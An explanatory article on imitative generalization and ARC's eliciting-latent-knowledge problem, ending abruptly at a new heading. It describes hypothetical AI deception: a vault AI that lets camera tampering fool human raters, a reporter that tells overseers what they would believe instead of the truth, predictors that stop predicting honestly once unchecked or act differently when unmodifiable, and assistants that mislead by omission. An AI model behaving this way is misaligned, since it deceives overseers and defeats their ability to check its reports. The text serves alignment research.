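# Having human overseers adopt a learned world model through imitative generalization

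## Why a question-answering AI may report human beliefs instead of what it knows

Imitative generalization is a proposed method for training AI systems that know more than their supervisors. It is needed when supervisors want to ask an AI about facts that it has learned and they cannot check. Developers search for knowledge that lets people predict known data well, give people that knowledge, and train an AI to imitate how they answer new questions. Many parts of the proposal are still unresolved.

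The usual statement of the problem comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on aligning future machine learning systems with human interests. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how to train a model to report what it has worked out about events that no camera shows. "Latent knowledge" is their term for information that a model uses to make its predictions but does not display in them.

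### The vault and the diamond

The running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates them. The AI relies on a *predictor*, a trained model that takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People watch these forecasts and judge whether the outcome looks good, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. The AI then searches many action sequences and picks one whose forecast the second model predicts people would judge good.

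Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and the footage doesn't always show what happened in the room. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera can produce footage as reassuring as a plan that protects the diamond. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes a crude case in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The human rater sees a safe diamond and approves, so training pushes the AI towards helping thieves do this. This can happen even if the AI could easily stop the thief, because letting him through may be an easier way to earn the same rating.

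More cameras and inspectors who visit the vault would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on either, because a capable enough system might defeat the extra sensors too. In their worst case, it incapacitates the inspectors and writes their reports. The owner is also already in a bad position if he has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from his own security system.

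"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" favors asking the model. A predictor that correctly forecasts what a hacked camera will show must somehow account for the hack, and the paper uses "knowing" about the hack only in this sense. The question "Is the diamond still in the room?" raises no deep philosophical difficulty. A truthful "no" would be enough to reject a plan, even if nobody could understand how the theft worked.

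The *reporter* is a second output of the predictor's network that answers questions in plain language. It shares all the computation the predictor uses to work out the situation. To train it, developers need questions with reliable answers, which come most naturally from easy cases. They let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is blatant, and have people label the results. They hope the reporter will keep answering honestly in cases where people can no longer tell what happened. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, since the predictor has already worked out the situation and the reporter might only have to translate.

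### Two reporters with the same score

To see how this could fail, they assume for simplicity that the predictor and the human labellers each reason with a *Bayes net*, a model of the world as variables joined by probabilistic dependencies. The variables are the nodes of the net, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. The net gives the probability of each node's values for every setting of the nodes that point to it. A node can stand for something as coarse as whether the diamond is in the room or as fine as the voltage on a wire.

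The predictor fixes the nodes for the first part of the video and for the actions, computes the probabilities of all the other nodes, and uses them to predict the second part of the video. A human labeller has a different net. She sees both parts of the video and the actions, infers the likely state of the nodes in her own net, and answers using the ones relevant to the question.

Developers want the reporter to be a *direct translator*, which converts the predictor's inferences into human concepts. Suppose the predictor has a node for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point, while the human has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator finds the points that the diamond occupies and sets the human node to the matching value.

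The *human simulator* uses almost none of the predictor's computation. It takes only the video and the actions, runs the human's own inference on them, and gives the answer a person would reach after seeing the same things. It therefore fills in the human's net with what she would believe, whereas the direct translator uses what she should believe.

Correct human labels cannot distinguish the human simulator from the direct translator. Each training label is the answer a labeller gives after seeing the whole video and the actions. The human simulator computes that answer, so its training error is zero by construction. The direct translator reports the truth as far as the predictor has learned it, and its error is also zero if the labellers were right in every training case. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its error, could then settle on either.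 A single labelling mistake favours the simulator, because the simulator reproduces the mistake and the translator is penalized for contradicting it. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about a language model that learns from lists of right and wrong answers: if one entry is false, "tell the truth" no longer fits the list, but "tell the questioner what he thinks is true" still does.

The difference appears once a stronger AI runs the vault and finds plans that fool people. A human simulator reports that the diamond is safe under those plans, so the search can again favor tampering with the camera.

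### A method built on the worst case

Nothing so far shows that training would produce a human simulator, but Christiano and colleagues treat the possibility as enough reason to reject the training strategy. They apply this rule throughout, using a game between a *builder* and a *breaker*. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a test case, such as a predictor and a human with different Bayes nets. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it might produce instead. Unless the builder can show that the breaker's scenario is incoherent, the builder needs a new strategy.

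The breaker must also meet a standard. The model must understand the question, its answer must be plainly wrong, and there must be good reason to think it had the right answer available, as when it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while its reporter denies the event. Borderline cases do not count. Swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with it is clearly theft, but it is unclear how to describe replacing its carbon atoms one by one over many years, so that case is excluded.

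Real networks do not reason with tidy Bayes nets, as Christiano and colleagues concede. They reply that a predictor could reason this way about at least some parts of the world, so a strategy meant to work for every predictor has to work for this one. They also doubt that a messier network would be easier to make honest, though they allow that messiness could delay the problem until models are larger. This reply seems fair as far as it goes. It would be odd if a scheme could get honest answers only from a complicated model, and nobody in this discussion has proposed a reason why complication should help.

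One reason to insist on the worst case is that a method relying on AI being unable to outwit people may break down soon after AI can, with little warning and little time to find a replacement. Another, which Christiano gives in *My research methodology*, is that a researcher can think of one way for an algorithm to fail much faster than anyone can establish how it behaves in practice. He drops a proposal as soon as he can tell a plausible story in which it yields an AI that deceives its makers and resists correction, or in which it costs too much to compete. He guessed at a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy that survives this test, and listed feasibility among his biggest concerns about the approach. The counterexamples below show that a guarantee is missing, but experiments are needed to find out how often a real system would fail.

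### Letting the vault's operator write the labels

The human simulator did well because the labels came from people who had only watched the video. An obvious fix is to take labels from someone who knows more than the video shows. A trusted person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then records what really happened.

Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could find by looking. After thinking briefly, the operator finds numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds her plan around number 9. An observer happens to think of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer and loses points, while the direct translator answers correctly.

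The breaker replies that the operator and observer share the same understanding of the world. If the operator had explained her plan, the observer would have understood it. The human Bayes net already contained everything he needed to detect vulnerability 9, but he didn't look there. So the breaker imagines a reporter that simulates a far more thorough observer who checks all hundred vulnerabilities. Perfect inference would take too much computation, but the reporter only needs to do the best inference it can. It will miss the operator's tampering only where the predictor has missed it too. In those cases the direct translator also errs, because it has nothing to translate, so the new data still contain no example that favours honesty.

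The two reporters give different answers later, when the vault's AI uses something that no human net contains. Christiano and colleagues suggest an attack that relies on a fact about transistors and corrupts a computer's memory under conditions that look innocuous to any person. A reporter that searches the human net will not find that attack there, however thorough the search. A direct translator would still report that the camera is no longer showing the room.

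### Having AI help people do science

If the danger comes from what people do not understand, one response is to help them understand more. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" for all the ordinary ways people learn about the world, from reading books to running experiments. People doing science unaided would be too slow to keep up with a fast-learning AI, so trustworthy AI assistants would have to do much of it. Proposals such as debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling aim to produce such assistants. Roughly, they train AI only on tasks that can be broken into smaller and smaller subtasks until a human can judge the smallest ones directly. None of these proposals is fully specified, but Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that they work and that the assistants report their findings honestly.

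An operator with such assistants could learn about the transistors, stage the attack herself and label the example correctly. A reporter that used only the original human net would get that example wrong.

The counterexample to this remedy concerns how much computation it needs. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that is *competitive*, meaning that it takes only slightly more computation than training the same system without the safety measure. The safe system should also run about as fast and predict about as well as this "unaligned benchmark". A solution that isn't competitive would be much less useful in practice, because developers would have a strong incentive to build the unsafe system instead.

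The predictor learned through gradient descent, which keeps whatever changes to the network improve its predictions. Humans, even with excellent assistants, learn through changes that people can understand. No known rule relates the resources these two processes need, and gradient descent may need far fewer for some kinds of knowledge. For example, Christiano and colleagues suggest that a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far fewer resources to train than a model that can explain why a given protein folds as it does. If so, assistants working within a competitive budget will bring people only part of what the predictor has learned. The bad reporter then does its best inference in the best human-understandable net that the budget allows. It matches every label the assisted operator can produce, but it fails when the vault's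 AI exploits something outside that net.

*My research methodology* describes a dilemma. An AI may find its model of the world by searching through so many candidate models that the search can't be split into pieces for assistants to check. Overseers fall behind economically if they refuse to use the resulting model, but if they use it, they can't see the off-screen events it represents, which is the same problem they had with the hacked camera.

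This counterexample is more speculative than the previous one, because the protein case is an intuition with no measurements to support it. Christiano and colleagues say a builder might yet show that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can, which would defeat the objection, but they do not see how the argument would go. The size of the gap is therefore an open empirical question, as is whether it exists at all for the facts that matter to safety.

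### Adopting what gradient descent finds

If gradient descent learns better than people do, people might adopt what it learns instead of trying to match it by their own methods, which is the idea behind imitative generalization. In its Bayes-net form, the method searches for the change to people's own net that lets them predict best with AI assistance. Ideally the search takes no more compute than training the unaligned benchmark would have. A *model-using overseer*, a person who reasons with the new net and usually has AI help, then operates the vault and labels what happened.

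If the search succeeds, it closes the gap between what science and gradient descent can discover, at least for the labels. The overseer can stage and recognize attacks that no practical programme of science would have uncovered, and a reporter confined to the scientific picture gives wrong answers about them. But Christiano and colleagues regard this proposal as even more speculative than using assistants, and they give a counterexample in which the best net contains no node for a diamond or a robber. The overseer would then have excellent forecasts but no evident way to answer the question.

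### Chronology

Paul Christiano described the procedure in 2020 under the name "learning the prior", and hoped it would overcome what he then saw as one of the largest remaining conceptual obstacles to amplification and debate. In 2021 Beth Barnes, who had worked on it with him at OpenAI, published a simpler explanation under the name imitative generalization. By its December 2021 report, ARC had concluded that neither imitative generalization nor its predecessors would solve the problem alone, and that training would also need a *regularizer*, a penalty that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

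Christiano put the chance of finding a solution that works in the worst case at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since changed its approach more than its aim. Its recruitment page, *Researcher (expression of interest)*, still refers applicants to the 2021 report for the high-level agenda, and describes the recent work as an attempt to formalize heuristic reasoning about neural networks. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a staff researcher describes a plan to estimate how often a network will behave catastrophically by studying its internal workings, without waiting for examples. He still considers it "a real technical problem" to distinguish an AI that makes the world good from one that makes its user think the world is good.

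## How imitative generalization works, step by step

Many rules fit any finite set of examples, so a learner needs some basis for choosing among them. A person has a *prior*, the probabilities she gives to hypotheses before she sees the data. A neural network has no explicit prior, but its design and training make some solutions easier to reach than others, which has much the same effect. Imitative generalization is meant to replace this implicit prior with a human one.

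### Why a network's preferences could be unsafe

*Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) calls the network's implicit prior "somewhat strange". Depending on the details, training may settle on the solution with the smallest weights, the one easiest to find by gradient descent, or the one that works best when random parts of the network are removed. None of these comes close to what a person would ideally believe after learning from the same data.

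In a companion essay, *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano argues that this mismatch is dangerous as well as wasteful. He starts from universal priors, which give some weight to every computable way of predicting. With enough data, any two universal priors lead to the same conclusions, but with limited data it matters how a good hypothesis gets its weight. It may get it directly, as a program that describes the world, or indirectly, as a program that first works out a better prior and then predicts with that. Suppose the prior favours short programs in a language where you have to type every character ten times. The shortest program that fits the data may then be an interpreter for a better language, followed by a description of the world in that language.

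Christiano suspects that the indirect programs would tend to be agents with goals. An agent can rule out most conceivable worlds by reasoning that it must exist in the world and that its choices must matter there. It could therefore predict better than a program drawn at random. But it might predict well only to serve another goal, and stop once nobody could check its predictions. Christiano is also concerned about the human simulator. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, written for an AI safety training programme, reports that he thinks the simulator may be simpler to learn than accurate answering, since it deals only in things that overseers can verify.

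These arguments are theoretical, and Christiano says it is unclear how serious the problems would be in practice. He prefers to give the system a good prior from the start, so that no program inside it can do better with a prior of its own.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized both essays for the *Alignment Newsletter*, doubted that unsafe priors need a separate remedy. *Inner alignment* is the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goal it was trained on, rather than another goal that led to the same behaviour in training. Shah thought that techniques that solve this problem might also deal with unsafe priors. Developers could then avoid imitative generalization, which may be much harder than ordinary training.

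His doubt is a good reason to discount the worry about scheming predictors, which is already an inner alignment problem. It is a weaker reason to discount the human simulator, a failure that *Notes on Learning the Prior* attributes mostly to the training objective. Better inner alignment would only make the system pursue that flawed objective more faithfully.

### From hiring a forecaster to searching for z

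Christiano builds up to the procedure from easier cases. Let D be a set of questions with known answers, such as forecasting questions from the last few years whose outcomes are now known. Let D′ be the questions that matter now, such as forecasting questions about the coming years.

If both sets are small, machine learning is unnecessary because a person can read all of D, learn from it and answer each question in D′. If D′ is large but D is still small, people can answer a random sample of D′, and developers can train a model to predict how they would answer the rest. The people apply what they learned from D to D′, so the model only has to copy human answers to questions of the same kind.

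The difficult case is when D has billions of examples but a person has time to read only a few pages. Someone or something else then has to extract the lessons for her. Those pages are z, the background material she takes as given while she answers. They might contain explicit methods for extrapolating trends, a few important assumptions, and estimates of many quantities. The best z is the one that would have worked best on the historical data, with a penalty for being implausible.

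Barnes explained the need for z on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, with an example from debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. One debater claims that a certain type of physics problem is easier to get right by using conservation of energy, and the other prefers to add up the forces. Neither has a logical argument, only experience of what worked in many past problems. To settle this within the debate, they would have to go back over those problems, and do so again for every similar dispute. With imitative generalization, developers go through the data once and keep the lessons in z, which the debaters can then cite. Barnes has said elsewhere that without z, debate could match this only by including branches as large as the whole training set, which would take a ridiculous amount of computation.

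### The procedure

Developers give every candidate z a score:

**score(z) = log prior(z) + Σ log likelihood(y | x, z)**

Here x is a question in D and y is its known answer, and the sum runs over all such pairs. The prior is how plausible people find z before they look at the data. The likelihood is the probability they would give to the correct answer if they assumed z was true. Logarithms turn a product of many small probabilities into a sum. The scores are negative, and a score closer to zero is better.

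The steps are as follows.

1. Developers show people candidate versions of z and ask how plausible they are. They also show people questions from D and ask how probable an answer would be if a given z were true.
2. They train one model to imitate the judgements of plausibility and another to imitate the judgements of likelihood.
3. They search for the z with the highest score, using these imitators in place of people.
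4. As the search moves to new candidates, they collect fresh human judgements about those candidates and retrain the imitators.
5. They give the winning z, usually written z\*, to people who use it to answer a random sample of questions from D′.
6. They train a final model to predict these answers, and use it on the rest of D′.

Few people could say whether a page of instructions has a probability of one in a thousand or one in a million. Barnes therefore suggests asking which of two candidates is more plausible, and Christiano suggests asking for the ratio between their probabilities. Neither question requires people to give absolute numbers, and the search needs only the differences between candidates. It needs the size of those differences as well as the ranking, because the score adds plausibility to fit. Methods for learning from comparisons usually infer the size from how consistently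 people prefer one option, but that measures agreement among labellers, which is not obviously the same as a log probability.

Retraining matters because the search selects for high scores, including any the imitator gives by mistake. An imitator trained only on early candidates may badly overrate a later one. But Christiano points out that it has to be accurate only in a small neighbourhood of the current z, which may make it little harder to train than an ordinary predictor.

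The likelihood imitator is trained only to predict what a person would say given x and z. Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the post, worried that it could store facts about the world in its own parameters and so improve the predictions without putting anything in z. Christiano replied that storing facts this way would not improve its performance on its training target. The true answers in D affect only the choice of z and never train the imitator directly, so any fact that improves the score has to go into z, where people can use it.

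### Why the score matches a Bayesian update

The formula follows from Bayes' rule, as *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows. Treat each z as a hypothesis. Its probability after someone has seen D is

**P(z | D) = P(z) × P(D | z) / P(D)**

The denominator is the same for every z, so it doesn't affect which z is most probable. If the examples are independent given z, P(D | z) is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers, and the logarithm of the numerator is the score above. The z with the highest score is therefore the one people would consider most probable if they could read all of D and update on it correctly.

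Human overseers judge the prior and the likelihood separately because the method is meant for cases where nobody could look at all the data. Barnes gave this reason when a reader of Barnes's written explanation asked why developers shouldn't ask people directly what they believe after seeing the data. A person can judge whether z is plausible in itself and say what z implies about one example. She never has to consider two examples together, and the computer adds up her judgments.

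This division of labour depends on the independence assumption, which can fail. Suppose D contains a thousand economic forecasts and z does not mention a recession that affected all of them. Someone reasoning with z will make a thousand related errors, but the formula counts them as a thousand separate pieces of evidence, so it greatly overstates the evidence for one z over another. A z that mentioned the recession would restore the independence, so leaving out a common cause is partly a failure of the search.

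The match with Bayes' rule also depends on human judgements that behave like probabilities, imitators that copy them accurately, and a search that finds the best candidate. A large z makes the first condition in particular harder to meet. In *learning the smooth prior*, Irving can imagine people judging single statements but has trouble seeing how to combine their judgements into a probability for the whole of z.

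### Huskies on snow and on grass

Barnes's example is a classifier for dog breeds. The human labellers know what dogs are, but they cannot tell the breeds apart and have no guidebook. They have only D, a set of labelled photographs in which all the huskies are on snow. In D′, some huskies are on grass.

A neural network might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that a husky is any picture with a lot of white in the lower half. Both rules do equally well on D, and nothing in an ordinary network strongly favours the sensible one.

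In imitative generalization, z is a set of instructions for labelling the photographs. Here are invented figures for two versions of z, in natural logarithms. The last row shows a variation.

| Instruction in z | Log prior | Log likelihood of D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a wolf-like dog | −5 | −20 | −25 |
| A husky is a picture with a white lower half | −12 | −20 | −32 |
| The same snow rule, if it fits D better | −12 | −12 | −24 |

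The rules in the first two rows both have a log likelihood of −20, so only the human prior separates them. People who know nothing about huskies still expect the name of a breed to refer to the dog and not to the ground under it, so they find the snow rule much less plausible. The wolf rule scores 7 points higher, which makes it about 1,100 times as probable. Labellers then receive the wolf rule with a photograph of a husky on grass, and they will probably call the dog a husky. With the snow rule, they would say it wasn't one.

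The last row changes only the fit. Suppose D also contains malamutes, which look much like huskies but were all photographed indoors. Labellers who use the wolf rule hesitate between the two breeds, while labellers who use the snow rule get nearly every picture right. The log likelihood of the snow rule rises to −12 and its score to −24, so it beats the wolf rule by one point. Developers would give the labellers the snow rule. The labellers would follow it and reject the husky on grass, and the final model would learn to do the same.

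A bad rule that fits the data well can therefore outscore the rule favored by the human prior, and this happens more easily as D grows. The prior gives the better rule a fixed advantage of 7 points, but every photograph adds to the difference in fit. If the snow rule gains 0.01 points per photograph, it catches up after 700 photographs. With billions of examples, the prior will mostly affect the choice between candidates that fit almost equally well.

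This problem is less serious than it sounds, because the search can consider rules other than these two. Instructions that explained how huskies differ from malamutes, perhaps by the colour of their eyes, could fit D as well as the snow rule and would be far more plausible, so they would score much higher. If the search still picks the snow rule, that is probably because it missed a better description or because nobody can put the better description into a form that labellers can use.

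On AXRP, Barnes gave a more worrying example, in which the instruction is to copy the output of a particular large neural network. This instruction fits the training data extremely well, but people who follow it learn nothing and still have to trust the network on new questions. The human prior therefore has to count heavily against it. Barnes wanted any z that extracts some understandable structure from the network to beat the z that treats it as a black box. She thought this seemed possible but was confused about how to represent z to achieve it. At the time, she did not think anyone had a version of the method that "actually seems like it would work".

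The husky problem is also unusually easy. People already know how to recognize dog breeds, and developers could give their labellers a book. Even without a book, the labellers could study D and make their own notes. The method is worth using only if the relationship between the pictures and the breeds is too complicated for people to work out from the examples. It also relies on models that are good enough to imitate the labellers. If the models aren't good enough, their quirks will again help determine the final answers.

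### One best z or an average over many

Bayesian reasoning normally keeps all the hypotheses, weights each by its probability, and averages their predictions. Choosing only the hypothesis with the highest score gives a maximum a posteriori estimate and discards the others.

With the first pair of husky scores this hardly matters, because the wolf rule has over 99.9% of the probability. In the second case the scores are −24 and −25, which gives the snow rule about 73% and the wolf rule about 27%. Suppose that labellers would give a 5% chance of "husky" to the dog on grass under the snow rule, and a 95% chance under the wolf rule (these figures are also invented). The single best z gives an answer of 5%, while the average over both rules is about 29%. The average is still too low, but it is uncertain enough that someone could see a need to check. Using only the best z hides the disagreement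 between the rules on the new kind of picture, where it would be useful to know about.

Averaging over many separate versions of z would take a lot of human work, since people would have to answer every question once for each version. The proposal instead tries to put the uncertainty inside z. Christiano describes z as "a full posterior", meaning a distribution over hypotheses, and gives the example of a z in which the reproduction number of a disease is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 3. Irving also wants to attach probabilities to the statements in z. The husky labellers could then be told that the breed probably depends on the dog's appearance but possibly on the background, and they could give intermediate answers.

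To allow for this, the log prior in the score becomes a penalty for how far z, as a distribution, departs from what people believed beforehand, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the likelihood term is the log likelihood averaged over the hypotheses in z, the z with the highest score is exactly the Bayesian posterior. But Christiano has people give one probability for each answer that already reflects their uncertainty about z. The score then uses the logarithm of an average instead of the average of the logarithms, so the highest-scoring z only approximates the posterior.

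It isn't settled whether the proposal uses a point estimate of z or a full posterior. Barnes said on AXRP that z was never meant as a point estimate. *Notes on Learning the Prior* replies that it is hard to find anything but a point estimate in any concrete description of the method, and works with that. This seems the right reading of the procedure as it stands. Anyone who wants the full posterior still has to explain how people would read, judge and reason with a large object full of probabilities.

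### How this differs from rewarding plausible explanations

A reader of Barnes's explanation asked about a simpler scheme, in which developers train an AI to predict the future and explain its reasoning, rewarding correct predictions and penalizing explanations that sound fishy. This scheme also combines accuracy with human judgements of plausibility, so it is fair to ask what imitative generalization adds.

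Barnes answered that nothing in the simpler scheme forces the explanation to match the reasoning that produced the prediction. An AI could detect huskies by looking for snow and then say that it had noticed the ears and the thick coat. Its predictions and explanations would both get full scores. Overseers who read the explanations would wrongly expect it to recognize a husky on grass.

In imitative generalization, developers measure the quality of an explanation, z, by giving it to people and seeing how well they predict with it. If z describes ears and coats, people look at ears and coats, and the likelihood measures how good their predictions are. A z that sounds sensible but doesn't help people predict gets a poor score, even if some hidden rule might have predicted well.

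Another reader illustrated this with two past battles, in which 50 soldiers beat 5 and 150 beat 15. At least three rules fit both results perfectly: the larger army wins; an even number of soldiers beats an odd number; or an army wins if it is exactly ten times as large as its opponent. For a coming battle of 50 against 10, the larger-army rule predicts a win for the 50, and the other two give no prediction. People find the larger-army rule far more plausible, so they use it for the new battle. Because the prediction comes from the rule they judged, the AI cannot predict by one rule while offering them another.

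This link holds between z and the people who use it, but it doesn't extend to the final model's internal workings. The final model learns only to give the same answers as those people and may reach them differently.

### What the final model still has to generalize

Machine learning is most reliable when a model's new inputs are drawn independently from the same source as its training examples. Such data is called *IID*, for "independent and identically distributed". The husky classifier failed because the backgrounds in its photographs changed from snow in training to grass in the new inputs. Imitative generalization is designed so that no model has to handle this kind of change.

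Developers keep collecting new human judgements as the search moves, so the plausibility imitator handles candidates like the ones people have just judged. The likelihood imitator handles questions from D, and people can judge as many of these as training requires. The final model learns from human answers to a random sample of D′ and then answers the rest of D′. Only people generalize from D to D′, when they apply z to unfamiliar questions. Christiano told one commenter that developers should never train a model on D and then run it on D′, and should instead train separate models for the two sets or a single model on examples from both.

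The commenter ESRogs asked whether the network's strange prior returns in the last step, since a neural network still learns to imitate the people. Christiano replied that developers can collect as many random samples from D′ as they like, and that neural networks do well under those conditions. This answers most of the worry, but another commenter observed that two networks with different designs would still give slightly different answers after the same training, so the network's prior still has some influence.

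Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on forecasting AI, raised a more serious objection. Suppose the final model learns from N human answers and then answers 10N questions. It cannot tell training from use, but it could answer each question catastrophically at random with a probability of 1 in 10N. It would then have about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers in training, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one in use. Random sampling shows that a model's answers are good on average, which is not enough if a single bad answer could cause a disaster.

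Christiano accepted this and said that developers would need other methods for failures too rare to appear in training. He also expected the final model to remain vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. He conceded that in the real world the questions will change between training and use.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* goes further and doubts that the method helps much with inner alignment. A model might imitate people only as a means to some other end, as Shah had also warned. Real data also do not come from one fixed source, so such a model might track the date, or notice when nobody could modify it any longer, and change its behaviour then.

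Christiano responds that these are ordinary robustness problems, and that developers could not begin to work on them without z. Someone testing a model for rare bad answers has to be able to recognize one. If no one has access to what the predictor has learned, the tester can't tell whether the diamond is really in the vault, and a model that is wrong every time could pass her tests.

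## Choosing a form of the learned model that people can use

A page of instructions may be enough to tell huskies from greyhounds, but z is supposed to hold whatever a large neural network could learn from billions of examples. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, also wants z to be easy to search for and understandable to people. These requirements conflict, and Barnes considers it a core difficulty of the method to find a form that meets them all. The main candidates are plain text, a neural network with annotated parts, and changes to a person's Bayes net.

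### Written instructions

Text can record anything people can put into words, including estimates and their uncertainty. A labeller answers a question by finding the relevant instructions and applying them to the case. She can understand each instruction, so she can also judge whether it is believable.

In his 2020 essay, Christiano wrote that text is in some sense "universal" if debate or amplification works at all. Limiting z to text would then rule nothing out in principle, but he expected that complex beliefs might need a text many orders of magnitude larger than the network trained to use it.

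Some knowledge is also hard to put into words at any reasonable length. Barnes thinks that explaining how to recognize dog breeds is probably much harder than showing someone a few examples. Labellers who look for features they can name may do worse than people who recognize a breed without knowing how. A diagram of each breed's main characteristics would help, but diagrams work because people are already very good at seeing. It is much less clear what would help someone understand instructions about how proteins fold.

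Barnes's example of a blind labeller shows how much written instructions normally rely on abilities the reader already has. "Look for pointed ears" is useless to someone who has only a list of pixel values. The labeller would need instructions that go through the image pixel by pixel, with the calculations for finding edges and other simple visual features. These instructions would be extremely long and very hard to follow, even if every one was correct. Instructions about proteins may be just as hard for anyone to follow.

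### A network with annotated parts

Barnes's second form leaves these calculations in a neural network and uses words only to describe what the network's parts do. Here z consists of the network's weights and a set of annotations, such as "neuron 327 indicates dog ears" and "the final neuron indicates a husky". The blind labeller runs a photograph through the network and checks which neurons respond. She can then label the photograph "husky" and answer other questions about it, such as whether the dog's tail is visible.

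She doesn't need to know how the ear detector works. Some parts can stay black boxes, so the written part of z can be much shorter. The search may be easier too, because developers can start with a network trained on D that already contains useful features, then adjust its weights and annotations together.

The weakness is that an annotation can be wrong. Suppose z labels the network's snow detector as a husky detector. On the snowy photographs in D, labellers who trust the annotation predict just as well as they would with a real husky detector, so people can catch the mistake only by using their prior. Barnes hopes people would notice something odd in the network's structure. If a high reading on a part labelled "snow" activates the part labelled "husky", with no contribution from ears, tail or coat, they can reject the annotations as implausible.

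This check depends on the other labels. If z called the snow detector "thick white coat", its connection to the husky detector would look sensible. Someone would have to test the detector itself, for example by showing it a snowfield with no dog. Sighted people can easily do that for the blind labeller, but for a network that predicts how proteins fold, nobody may be able to say what a part should respond to.

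Developers also have to decide how finely to annotate. If only the final neuron has a label, z is little more than an instruction to copy the network's output. More annotations let them check more, but also give them more to understand. Barnes does not know what kind of annotations would let a person use everything the network has learned, or even judge whether its computation is plausible.

Christiano moved towards this form after publishing his essay. Replying to a reader, he argued that a network's weights are already a compressed record of D. Since z only has to compete with those weights, he expected it to be roughly the same size. He had come to think that z must reflect the structure of the network that developers would otherwise have trained. His main reservation was that this seemed really hard, and "maybe in some sense just a reframing of the original problem". This reservation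 is serious because a z that closely resembles the original network may be just as hard to read.

### Changes to a person's Bayes net

In ARC's version, z is a change to the net of variables a person already reasons with. It can add a variable, connect two variables she thought were unrelated, or change a probability. She answers questions by working out what her observations imply in the new net.

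Take the attack on the SmartVault that corrupts a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. Suppose the overseer's net already has a node for whether someone has corrupted the camera, and she gives this a probability of 0.1%. The change adds a node for a certain pattern of memory use and an arrow from it to the camera node. With invented figures, let the pattern raise the probability of corruption to 90%. A corrupted camera always shows the diamond, while a working camera shows it 95% of the time. The overseer sees the diamond on the screen and finds the pattern in the computer's log. The probability that someone has corrupted the camera is now

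**0.90 × 1 / (0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.90**

Without the new arrow, the log would not change her estimate of about 0.1%. The arrow gives her a reason to distrust footage that looks exactly the same as before.

A real overseer has no diagram of her beliefs that a computer could edit. The method has to learn what people would predict after a given change. A reader asked ARC what there was to learn, since a Bayes net already determines its own probabilities. ARC's researchers answered that they represent a change to the net only as information that would lead a person to change her predictions. Exact inference is generally impractical even in very simple models, so they could work out the consequences only by asking the person, who can apparently produce an acceptable approximation.

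The overseer still needs the information as text, an annotated network or something else she can use. The Bayes net is therefore more useful for analysing the method than for building it. It gives a precise way to describe failures, such as when the best net has no node for a diamond, but it doesn't specify what developers should show their overseers.

### Consulting a z too large to read

Christiano's essay considers a z that is trillions of words long. A person reading continuously at 250 words a minute would need about 7,600 years to finish one trillion words. She would have to work as an *amplified human*, with many AI assistants that each handle a small part of the task.

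With amplification, the overseer divides her question into smaller ones, and her assistants look up what z implies about each. With debate, two AI systems argue over what to predict if everything in z is true. Each quotes short passages from z to support its answer, and the overseer judges the argument though she understands almost nothing else in z.

Nobody would have to store the whole text either, because a second model could produce whichever part someone asked for. Christiano thought a single long string of words probably wouldn't work this way, and preferred a z arranged in levels. Each complex item would refer to slightly simpler ones, down to items a person could read directly. The model would then have to unpack only one level at a time.

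In a 2021 interview with Filan on AXRP, Christiano explained why small steps might help people supervise conclusions they could not reach themselves. He imagined an AI that starts with some facts and repeatedly applies rules to derive new ones. A person may have no idea whether the thousandth conclusion is true, but she has a much better chance of judging it if she can see the facts the AI had after 999 steps. Developers could use these judgements to train the AI to report what it has derived. Christiano called this a very unrealistic picture of how an AI works.

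Long chains also need very reliable judgements. Suppose a person judges each step correctly 99.9% of the time. If her errors are independent and nothing later corrects them, she has about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps without a mistake.

The main assumption about the assistants, which Barnes states in a footnote, is that the overseer has an aligned model with enough time and capacity to read and manipulate z and pull out the relevant parts for her. This is somewhat circular, since imitative generalization is supposed to help with aligning models. The circularity is limited because she can check a claim about what z contains by opening z at that place, while she can't check a claim about the vault by looking at a hacked camera. But she can't easily check that nothing is missing, so an assistant that leaves out the one passage about corrupted memory can mislead her without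 making a false statement. In a debate, an opponent that finds the missing passage has a reason to quote it, but it may not find it.

A reader of Barnes's explanation asked whether z makes such assistants safer or only more capable. Barnes answered that the two are hard to separate. When an answer depends on a huge dataset, overseers without z can go back through the data or refuse to trust the answer, and either choice makes the system less useful. They can also hope the answer is correct, which is a safety problem.

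Christiano later became less optimistic about compressing an enormous z into a smaller model. He decided to start with the case where people have plenty of time to study a z as large as the network's weights, and to consider people with limited time only after that worked. Even this easier case has no worked-out solution.

### Microscope AI

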